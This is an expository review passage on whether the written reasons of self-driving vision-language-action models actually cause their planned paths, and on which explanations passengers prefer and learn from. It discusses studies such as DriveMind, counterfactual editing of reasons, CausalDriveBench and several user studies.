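One way to test whether written reasons affect driving is to train otherwise identical models with and without them. Song, Huai and colleagues built DriveMind for this purpose, a dataset of about 50,000 samples of real driving from 61 types of situation (*More Than Meets the Eye?*, 2025). Each sample separates the camera images from the "priors", which are text descriptions of the car's current motion, its past positions and its navigation goal.

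The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons in DriveMind. It received the images, accurate data about the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, and had to explain the logic behind that path. So these reasons, too, were written after the driver had made the decision.

Song and colleagues trained several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each with different information, and compared their plans for the next three seconds:

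| Version | Score against recorded driving | Score in simulation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, writes reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| All inputs, no reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| No camera images, no reasons | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Writes reasons, no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Writes reasons, no past positions or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 | 5.3% |
| Writes reasons, no priors at all | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

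Leaving out the reasons barely affected the planning, but leaving out the priors made it much worse. Most surprisingly, the model in the third row, which had no images or reasons, drove as well as the full model, apparently by continuing its recent motion towards its destination. This resembles the inertia problem in older networks that learned to drive by imitation.

Two further tests support this reading. In the first, Song and colleagues took the version that writes reasons and replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. Its simulation score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In the second, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but the written reason still justified the original one. In the version with extra reinforcement learning, this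 contradiction appeared in every sample they inspected.

They also tested that version by adding a small sideways speed to its description of the car's motion, equal to 10% of the forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. A planner should take its speed readings seriously, but this is an overreaction. (The model's attention while planning also went mainly to text and hardly at all to images, although attention is weak evidence of influence.)

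Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't drive the planning. The evidence for this is strong in their models, but the high score of the version without images suggests that the test may be too easy to show whether reasoning helps. If a car can do well for three seconds by extrapolating its own motion, reasoning has little chance to improve the result. The simulated traffic also replayed recorded movements and did not react to the ego vehicle. A harder test, such as one where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, might show clearer differences between the versions.

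### Editing the reasons of finished models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model's path depends on its own text. This criticism applies to the training comparison, but less to Song and colleagues' test with swapped decisions. That test changed the text of a trained model, though it measured only whether the driving score fell, and a path can change without becoming worse.

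The team, from the Korean university KAIST, tested four published models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, fed it back in and had the model complete the path from there. They used five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** the text.
- **Fill** its place with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap** the decision for one from another scene.
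- **Rewrite** the decision. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.
- **Negate** the decision, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the way is clear.

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each reason, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

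effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

If a rewritten decision shifts the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase shifts it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For scale, they measured how far each model's path shifted when they blanked the camera images. The table gives the average shift along the path in metres, leaving out the filler test:

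| Model and test scenes | Delete | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

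For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting AutoVLA's reason moved its path much further than giving it a decision from an unrelated scene. These networks learned to plan with text in place, so removing it may disrupt them whatever it said. ORION's planner receives an internal signal from the language model rather than the written words, which may be why rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

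The meaning of the text clearly affected Alpamayo-1.5. The largest effect, from rewriting the decision, was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 differs from the published version of Alpamayo-R1 only in having been trained with reinforcement learning. That training may therefore have strengthened the influence of the text. But although a false sentence could change the car's path, deleting the model's reason moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did, so the car would have followed much the same path without any sentence.

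Manalu and colleagues describe the connection between reasoning and driving as weak. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and nobody would expect a single sentence to have as large an effect. A strong response to the text is also not always desirable. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and someone changes the text to "the way is clear", a safe car should still stop. But a car that stops because of the images and ignores the false sentence may well have ignored the true one too.

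A but-for test that changes only the text can also underestimate the text's role. If the images and the sentence are each enough to make the car stop, the car will still stop when the sentence changes. A fuller test would change the text and hide the part of the image that supports it.

*GridDriver* (2026), which introduces a language-based planner run on a research vehicle, also reports that changes to the language influenced the plan. Its developers still found problems with how consistent the reasoning was and how well it matched the images.

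### Removing the object that the model named

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images. They found the object that a model had given as its reason, erased it from every camera view with image-editing software, and ran the model again. The software could also remove the object's shadows and reflections, and the team discarded scenes where traces of the object remained. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

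The new reasons consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The paths did not always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. In that scene, the truck was a cause of the stated reason but not of the path. Manalu and colleagues do not count how often this happened, so the example shows only that it can happen.

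A model's driving can also change while its written reasons stay the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Feng and colleagues in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but did not alter its written reasons.

### Does the car go the way it says?

Manalu and colleagues' simplest test needs no editing. They took every scene in which a model's reason committed it to going left or right, and checked on which side its path ended:

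| Model and test scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Taken at face value, this result means that a passenger who read "nudge right" on the screen would have learned nothing about which way the car was about to go.

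The shape of the road could explain part of this. The test uses the sideways position of the path's endpoint, and Manalu and colleagues mention no correction for bends. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in the six seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the lane moves it sideways by about:

60² / (2 × 500) = 3.6 metres

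If the car also moves half a metre to the right to pass a parked van, it still ends up about three metres to the left of where it was first heading, so the test would count its accurate statement as false. A car may also be back in the middle of the lane by the end of the six seconds, which would hide the manoeuvre completely.

Bends unrelated to the stated direction would push the agreement towards 50%, which is close to what the Alpamayo models scored. They would matter less for AutoVLA if its "left" and "right" mostly refer to turns at junctions, as the seven metres between its endpoints suggest. The distance between Alpamayo's endpoints is also inconclusive. Real half-metre nudges should put the two medians about a metre apart, but if bends scatter the endpoints by several metres, 155 scenes may be too few to show that gap. Measuring each path against the centre of its lane would be a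 fairer test. Until someone does this, the 46% is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's path contradicts its text, and the tests with edited reasons and erased objects are better evidence that the two can fail to match.

AutoVLA has the opposite problem. Its text matched its path in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, but replacing the decision in that text with one from another scene barely changed the path. Something else must produce most of the agreement, possibly the driving instruction AutoVLA receives as input, since an instruction to turn left could lead to both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. AutoVLA described its own driving more accurately than the other models compared, but another model's driving depended more on what it wrote.

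### Questions about which objects matter

A model might also give poor reasons because it can't tell which objects matter in the first place. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, test this with 7,285 questions about 850 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. They sort the visible objects into three groups:

- An **active** object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the last two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or direction would be different.
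- A **dormant** object does not affect the car now, but could start to within half a second through a single realistic change in what it does.
- A **distractor** is visible but neither active nor dormant.

When a car drives through a green light, the light is active. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, because one step into the road would change what the car should do. A car parked on the far shoulder is a distractor.

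The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's scheme, as well as identifying causal relations. For example, a model may be asked what would change if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Most questions need a yes or no and the rest have four options, so random guessing would score 45.8%. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%, and four of the 13 models scored below chance.

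Alpamayo-1.5 was among those four, with 36.9%. Its language component comes from the same family as Cosmos-Reason-2, so Chembu and colleagues calculate that training it to drive lowered its score by about 34 percentage points. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only about two points lower than the general-purpose model it was built from. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training, which seems plausible, but they had only four such pairs to compare. They also counted any answer their software couldn't read as wrong, so a score below chance may partly reflect a model's failure to answer in the required format.

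Driving models were on average 6.8 points more accurate on active objects than on distractors, which suggests that they tend to treat any conspicuous object as a cause. The general-purpose models had the opposite tendency. Every model's reasoning was weakest on the conditions under which an object would start or stop mattering, with an average grade of 0.54 out of 2.

The correct answers are judgements, because a human was driving in the recordings and nobody can rerun that drive without the pedestrian. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the causal relations in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the resulting graphs, mostly by changing an object's group. A later check of 365 questions found errors in fewer than 1%, which is reassuring about the labelling but can't confirm how the driver would have behaved if the pedestrian hadn't been there.

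Chembu and colleagues also had the models plan paths, and compared each model's paths with its answers. Across the 13 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.1) between the share of correct answers and the error in the planned path. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also doesn't show whether any one model's reasoning affects its own path.

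The paths that models planned for altered scenes are more direct evidence on that. When the prompt changed the scene, for instance by turning a light red, a model that had understood the change should have adjusted its path, but UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres. Many models either kept to their original path or swerved far from a sensible one. The paths counted as correct came from an AI-assisted process that checked for collisions and for leaving the road, so a model could deviate from them and still be driving reasonably.

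On one scene, Chembu and colleagues gave models contradictory reasons while hiding different inputs. This kind of test could show whether a model relies on the text when it can't use the images. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change under any combination, and OpenREAD's didn't change as long as it could use the images. The Alpamayo result differs from the half-metre effects that Manalu and colleagues found across hundreds of scenes, and one scene isn't enough to explain why.

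### Taking the reasons from a planner's own record

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* that models write unfaithful reasons because they learn from explanations written after the event. To address this, the researchers take both the reason and the path in each training example from a rule-based planner, whose calculation can be recorded step by step.

They used three such planners in simulation. One follows the car in front, adjusting its speed to the size of the gap and how fast the gap is closing. Another adds rules for changing lanes. The third generates several possible paths, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. For each type of situation, they picked the planner that had driven best. They then turned its record into text with four parts: the scene, the constraint in force, the options considered and the decision. At the junction, the text might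 state that the car ahead is slowing, that the gap is too small, that keeping speed would be unsafe and that the self-driving car will therefore brake.

A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write this text and then produce the path. Gao and colleagues compared three versions, which learned from the same paths:

| Training text | Average error over 3 s, three cameras | Paths missing the target, three cameras | Average error over 3 s, eight cameras | Paths missing the target, eight cameras |
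|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.3% | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| Short | 0.28 m | 6.9% | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.4% | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

Learning to give reasons improved the driving considerably, unlike in DriveMind. This may be because GPT-4.1 had to guess why a human driver chose a path, while the planner's record contains the constraints and rejected options that determined its path.

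Gao and colleagues describe the resulting reasons as connected to the action "by construction". This is true of the rule-based planner, but the network that imitates the planner would drive the car. That network could learn to write the planner's reasons and copy its paths through partly separate computations, just as AutoVLA's text and path agree even though one has little influence on the other. The lower errors show that the text helped the network learn, but showing that the trained network uses its text would require editing that text and measuring the path, as Manalu and colleagues did.

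The repair also has practical limits. All the training and testing took place in simulation, and the tests measured how closely the model copied the planner's path without letting it control a car. The model picks up the weaknesses of the planners it learns from. When it learned only from the planner with lane-change rules, which can't handle most junctions, its average error rose above three metres. Longer reasons take more time to generate, though the short version of the reasons kept most of the benefit.

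### Making the planner obey checked facts

Jain and colleagues leave an existing end-to-end planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and don't require it to reason. A separate vision-language model fills in a fact sheet about the scene, with entries such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free space on either side.

The planner proposes 32 paths and ranks them. A simple program then rejects any path that conflicts with the fact sheet, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light, entering an oncoming lane or passing within half a metre of another road user. The car takes the highest-ranked path that remains, or the planner's original choice if none does. Whenever this check changes the path, the program can output the fact that ruled out the original one. That fact is a cause of the change, because without it the program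 would have left the path alone.

Such an explanation can be faithful but wrong about the road. In difficult test scenes, the check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them. The fact sheet also missed about a third of red lights in real images. An investigator could at least find the error by comparing the stated fact with the recording, which is much harder when the reason had no definite effect on the driving.

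Jain and colleagues were unusually careful in testing whether the facts also improved the driving. On the difficult scenes, the planner alone scored 41.2 points and the planner with the fact check scored 43.6. Any program that changes paths might do some good by accident, so they also changed the path in the same frames without consulting the facts:

| Source of the facts | Score | Gain over the planner alone | Gain over changing the same frames without facts |
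|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Maps and exact annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Exact facts clearly helped. The model's own facts may have helped, but the last interval in the first row includes zero. More accurate facts didn't reliably help. After further training corrected the most common mistakes on the fact sheet, the gain over the planner alone shrank from 2.4 to 1.2 points.

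They also fed the facts to two learned components in place of the fixed program. Removing the facts changed one component's choice in more than a third of frames, so the facts clearly influenced it. That component still drove no better with them, and nobody could tell which fact had led to which choice. Both components were weaker than the original planner, so a better design might make more use of the facts.

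In an improved version of the whole system, the fact check only limited how far the car could travel. It raised the score by a negligible 0.3 points on difficult scenes and lowered it by 2.0 points on ordinary ones, mostly because the car stopped when it could safely have continued. The limit helped where the original planner was about to fail, but using facts from an unrelated scene helped about as much. The benefit seems to have come from stopping earlier, whether or not the reason for stopping was correct.

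The fact check also explains only part of what the car does. It changed the car's path in about a fifth of the difficult frames. In the others, the car followed the planner's first choice, and the program had no reason to give for that choice. When the program did reject a path, the fact explained why the car didn't take it, but not why the planner preferred the path the car took instead.

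## What kinds of explanation people give and prefer

Even after tests have established the true causes of a manoeuvre, someone has to decide which one or two the car should mention to answer a passenger's question, and how to phrase them. In their tests on a simulated highway, Nashed and colleagues compared lists of the top seven causes, which is probably more than a passenger wants to hear during a ride.

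### Choosing causes from the list

Suppose a self-driving car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops when it can see round the corner and detects pedestrians at a crossing. The building explains why the car slowed instead of taking the corner at normal speed, and the pedestrians explain why it stopped instead of creeping forward. Both belong on a full list of causes, but a passenger who asks one of these questions needs only the cause that answers it.

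*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for software agents that store their goals, beliefs and preferences explicitly. The procedure answers "why X instead of F?" by filtering the full list of reasons for X. It removes goals that X and F share and conditions that mattered only for earlier actions, leaving the reasons that bear on the choice between the two.

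In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee from the office kitchen picks up its own staff card. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague who also has coffee was out, and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. When asked why it took its own card instead of someone else's, the agent gives only two reasons: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive answer (why the agent did one thing instead of another) stayed about the same length even as the full explanation grew beyond ten reasons.

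Passengers often don't say which alternative they have in mind. The procedure then keeps every reason that would matter for at least one feasible alternative, which makes the answer longer. A car could instead guess the alternative, but a wrong guess may remove the reason the passenger wanted. Winikoff saw signs of this when 104 people compared full and contrastive explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios, the full version in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive version explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Participants may never have thought of tossing it, and the contrastive version left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

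### Three ways to explain one stop

The car can also phrase its reason for stopping at the crossing in different ways:

| Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Teleological | "To let the pedestrians cross safely" |
| Mechanistic | "Because two pedestrians were waiting to cross" |
| Counterfactual | "If nobody had been at the crossing, the car would have driven on" |

The mechanistic and counterfactual answers identify the same cause. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compared explanations for automated homes and offices with 17 participants, describes a similar overlap. In scenes where the user couldn't have changed any of the relevant conditions, its causal and counterfactual explanations differed only in wording. The teleological answer adds the purpose of the stop, but it leaves the passenger to infer that the car had detected someone.

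A contrastive question, such as "Why did you stop instead of driving on?", is about something the car did. It differs from a counterfactual question, such as "What would you have done if the crossing had been empty?", which is about something that didn't happen. A car could answer the contrastive question in any of the three ways.

### What people wrote and how others rated it

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of explanation people give and which they like. They made 14 animated clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show traffic from above with one car in blue. In one clip, the blue car stops at the crossing just described. In others, it overtakes a slowing vehicle, enters a roundabout or brakes hard when a ball rolls into the road.

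In the first part, 54 people in the United States each watched seven clips, knowing where the blue car was heading. For each clip they responded to four prompts:

- **Descriptive:** describe what the car did.
- **Teleological:** explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- **Mechanistic:** explain how the scene influenced it.
- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

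The instructions called the blue car a "self-driving car" for half of the writers and a "car" for the other half. After removing unusable responses, the researchers had 1,347 texts, 986 of them responses to the last three prompts.

In the second part, 382 other people rated those 986 explanations. Each person watched one clip and judged 13 explanations of it, and every explanation had five to seven raters, which produced 5,222 sets of ratings. Raters scored whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the researchers averaged these three scores into one measure of quality. Raters also judged how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. The researchers published the texts and ratings as the HEADD dataset, a name they had already used for the explanations collected in the CEMA study.

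Explanations written for the mechanistic prompt (coefficient 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and the teleological prompt (0.09, 0.05 to 0.13) scored higher than those for the counterfactual prompt. Asking for a purpose (teleological) therefore produced no better explanations than asking for an influence (mechanistic).

Whatever the prompt, raters gave higher scores to explanations that they thought dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This perceived purpose predicted quality better than mentions of other road users or of the road and its rules. It was also the best predictor of whether raters agreed that an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The prompts had only a weak effect on that agreement.

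Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) combined at least two kinds. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to" or "wait to". That figure comes from a crude keyword search, since "wait to" could also describe the pedestrians, but it fits the general pattern. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

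Calling the car self-driving made no difference to how much purpose raters found in the explanations or how highly they rated them. The statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1. But only the people who wrote the explanations saw different labels, because the rating questions described the car as self-driving for everyone. The study therefore shows that people explain human and automated driving in much the same way, but not that they would rate the same explanation equally if they believed a human was driving.

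### A small effect and an uneven comparison

Scores differed little between prompts on a five-point scale, but varied far more between individual explanations. The published examples for the crossing clip overlap widely, with scores from 2.06 to 4.8 for teleological explanations, 2 to 4.78 for mechanistic ones and 2.13 to 4.33 for counterfactual ones. The best teleological example mentioned traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety, while the worst said that the car "just followed the directions". A developer would gain more from avoiding empty explanations than from choosing the right kind.

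The comparison between prompts was also uneven. The teleological and mechanistic prompts asked writers to explain the car's actions, but the counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and said the new actions needn't be sensible. Raters then judged how well each text explained "why the self-driving car behaved as it did", so a writer could follow the counterfactual prompt fully and still score badly. Some writers couldn't think of any change that would have altered the car's actions, especially in clips of a sharp bend and a motorway merge.

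Length doesn't explain why the counterfactual explanations scored lower. They were the longest, at about 25 words on average, and longer explanations generally scored higher. The gap also remained when the researchers controlled for length and sentence structure. The complexity of the task may matter more. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations of a simple alcohol-limit algorithm, but Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to treat a self-driving car as an agent with goals.

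The design may also have favoured explanations by purpose because the raters, unlike the people who wrote the explanations, did not know the blue car's destination. A sentence such as "it overtook so that it could reach its exit sooner" therefore told them something new about the trip, but a passenger who chose the destination would learn less from it. The same people also rated both purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on both.

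The setting also differed from a real ride. A viewer looking down on a junction can see pedestrians whom a building would hide from a passenger, and the raters were in no danger when the blue car braked. All the participants were native English speakers in the United States, so people elsewhere may have different preferences. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that sentences such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may make people think of the car as human, and may draw attention away from its designers after a crash.

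### How a purpose can be a cause

"The car stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrians" can be a causal explanation, even though it seems to explain the stop by something that comes after it. The cause can be the planner's goal of avoiding a collision. Both that goal and the prediction of a collision exist before the car brakes.

A goal can explain more than one action. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a driver who intends to go home and would take another route if the usual one were closed. The intention would still cause the driver to get home, but by different turns. This is one reason goals are useful for predicting behaviour.

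A counterfactual can also express a purpose, but it has to change the car's action instead of its surroundings. "If the pedestrians had not been there, the car would not have stopped" gives the cause of the stop, while "Had it not stopped, it would have hit them" implies that the car stopped to avoid hitting them. The study used a counterfactual prompt about changes to the surroundings, so its low scores are little evidence about counterfactuals that imply a purpose.

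In the published examples for the crossing clip, the highest-scoring counterfactual described an empty crossing. Two others, in which the car kept going and perhaps caused an accident, scored only 3 and 2.13. But both were vaguely worded, and two examples are too few to show that people dislike this kind of counterfactual.

Whether the purpose is the real reason depends on the planner. Let P be 1 if pedestrians are on the crossing and 0 if not, c the cost that the planner assigns to hitting them, and d the smaller cost of a delay. A planner that weighs consequences might stop (B = 1) under this rule:

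B = 1 if P × c > d, otherwise 0

Another planner might have learned from recordings that human drivers stop when people are on a crossing. Its rule is simply B = P, with no costs. The two planners respond to the possible changes as follows:

| Change | Planner that weighs costs | Planner that copies drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrians, do(P = 0) | Drives on | Drives on |
| Prevent the stop, do(B = 0) | Hits the pedestrians | Hits the pedestrians |
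| Make a collision cost nothing, do(c = 0) | Drives on | Has no such cost to change |

Suppose two self-driving cars stop for pedestrians, one using a planner that weighs costs and the other using a planner that learned from human drivers. "Had it not stopped, it would have hit them" is true of both cars. "It stopped to avoid hitting them" is a faithful explanation only for the first, because in the second case the human drivers it learned from had that purpose, not the planner. An engineer can distinguish the two by changing the planner's objective, but watching the car stop or removing the pedestrians gives the same result for both.

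### Causal explanations against older methods

Nashed and colleagues tested whether people prefer the explanations that their causal method generates. They recruited 189 people from the United States and Canada and showed them three short clips of a simulated car changing speed or lane on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the causal method, one for each type of explanation it generates: state factors, rewards, transitions and values. The other three came from older methods that use rules of thumb to pick out important factors. All seven used the same template, "The car did this because...", even when the method did not test for causes.

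The average preferences formed this order:

1. State factors and values from the new method, tied
2. State factors from an older method
3. Rewards and transitions from the new method, tied
4. Rewards from an older method
5. Transitions from an older method

People ranked the causal version higher for each of the three types of explanation that an older method also offered. But the type of information also mattered, since they ranked the older method's state factors above the causal method's rewards and transitions. They apparently preferred facts about the road, even imperfectly chosen ones, to well-tested facts about the planner's scoring or probabilities.

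In one example, the older method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane, which is a weak reason to leave it. The causal method's explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is clearly better, but participants may have preferred it because it is longer and more complete. The study didn't compare causal and non-causal explanations with equal amounts of detail.

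Rewards ranked low, which seems to conflict with the preference for purposes, since rewards encode what the planner is trying to achieve. Values, which refer to situations the car expects to reach, tied for first. People may like hearing where an action is leading more than how heavily the planner weighs each result.

In a second experiment, Nashed and colleagues asked 199 people to imagine being either a passenger with no control or a driver who could take over. Each participant saw eight clips, each with one explanation from the causal method. The two groups rated value-based explanations differently, but the researchers found no reliable difference for the other types. After reading each explanation, the imagined drivers also said whether they would take control. They chose to do so least often after explanations based on state factors and generally most often after those based on rewards.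 An explanation can affect what people say they would do, but the experiment doesn't show whether taking over would have been the right decision.

### What a preference rating measures

Ratings are a sensible way to learn whether people consider an explanation clear, relevant and worth hearing. If a car has two true reasons for braking, ratings can help its developers decide which one to display. They can also show that an explanation answers the wrong question, as with the robot's pancake.

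In the second experiment by Nashed and colleagues, ratings of trust, understanding and the need for an explanation rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.69. Participants may partly have been recording one general impression three times, so the ratings are less useful for measuring separate effects.

The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that increase their trust or confidence in a system. Winikoff found that contrastive explanations increased trust in both the robot and the drone, although people didn't consistently prefer them. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

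Satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that a person has learned from it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports experiments in which people had to choose the best age to claim Social Security. Some received useful explanations and others empty ones. Both groups were equally satisfied, but those with useful explanations did better on objective tests of understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in a system's behaviour.

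People's ratings are weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. Gyevnar and colleagues report that people rated CEMA's explanations as highly as good human-written ones, but a rater who sees only the traffic can't check what the planner computed.

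## Whether people understand the car better

A passenger who hears "because the light was red" may feel that they understand the stop but still not know what the car will do at the next junction. Ratings measure this feeling of understanding. Gyevnar and colleagues, for example, asked people how much an explanation would help them understand the causes of the car's actions. Testing whether people do understand requires a task with right answers, such as predicting the car's next action, finding the cause of a failure, or judging which driver was at fault.

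*ACTER* (2024) showed people crashes on a simulated highway, with counterfactual explanations of how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. The explanations made participants more confident that they understood the system, but did not help non-experts diagnose or correct its failures.

A prediction test also has to include situations where different explanations lead to different predictions. Take the planner that ignores traffic lights and copies the car in front. After a stop, one passenger hears the plausible explanation, "because the light was red", and another hears the faithful one, "because the car ahead slowed". Both will correctly predict a stop whenever the light is red and the car ahead is slowing, so both would get full marks on a test of ordinary traffic. At a red light with no car ahead, the first passenger will expect the car to stop, and only the second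 will realise that it may drive on.

### Testing what people are aware of

Many driving researchers test situation awareness, or knowing what is going on around the car. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) uses Endsley's standard model, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the junction, a passenger might notice the red light, realise the car has to stop, and expect it to move off on green. Passengers in that study also asked questions to check whether the car was aware of its surroundings.

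SAGAT, an established test, interrupts a drive with factual questions at each level. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) used it with people who played the game Fruit Ninja while the car drove itself and vibrations warned them about the road ahead. The vibrations helped only with some events and levels. When the road was closed, for instance, they significantly improved answers about what would happen next, but not those at the other two levels. Some questions had fewer than ten answers per condition, so the test may have missed other effects.

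Questionnaires are easier to use, but they measure the feeling again. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) varied how much a highly automated car told its passengers. Its awareness score combines three self-ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The average was 12.23 − (13.74 − 18.00) = 16.49 with the least information and 15.77 − (11.71 − 17.31) = 21.37 with the most. The rise in rated understanding was statistically significant, but the difference between the two total scores was not. A passenger who misunderstood the announcements could still have given high ratings.

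### Four kinds of explanation and a quiz

The most direct test of causal explanations comes from Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, in *Why Not Explain?*. They recruited 101 people in the United Kingdom for an online study, which Omeiza describes in full in his thesis. Participants looked at 24 traffic scenarios, each a sequence of still images with captions explaining what a self-driving car was doing. The car turned left or merged in four types of situation:

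- **Normative:** everyone obeyed the rules.
- **Near miss:** another road user broke a rule, and the car avoided a collision.
- **Collision:** another road user broke a rule, and the car failed to avoid a collision.
- **Emergency:** an emergency vehicle had priority.

To reduce the advantage of driving experience, the researchers made traffic keep to the right and invented some road signs.

Each person saw only one kind of caption, then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about scenarios without captions. Ten asked what the car would do next, ten asked who had or hadn't broken a rule, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted the scene. Someone guessing would get 7.5 right on average.

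| Caption | Content in a near miss | People | Quiz score, out of 30 | Rating of the explanations, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | The action, the unexpected event and the broken rule | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | Why the car did not do something else, with the rule stated emphatically | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | An action and its outcome | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | The action alone | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

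Omeiza and colleagues count the first three as causal and conclude that causal explanations improved task performance and understanding. But the improvement comes mainly from the why-not captions. Only that group had a significantly higher total than the what group. The why and what-if groups together averaged 16.7, barely more than the 16.1 averaged by people who were supposed to get no reasons.

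The why-not group was significantly better than every other group at predicting the car's actions and at identifying who had broken a rule. Neither the why-not group nor the why group did significantly better than the what group on the questions about which statement fitted the scene. The kind of caption made a significant difference in collisions and emergencies, but not in normative scenarios or near misses.

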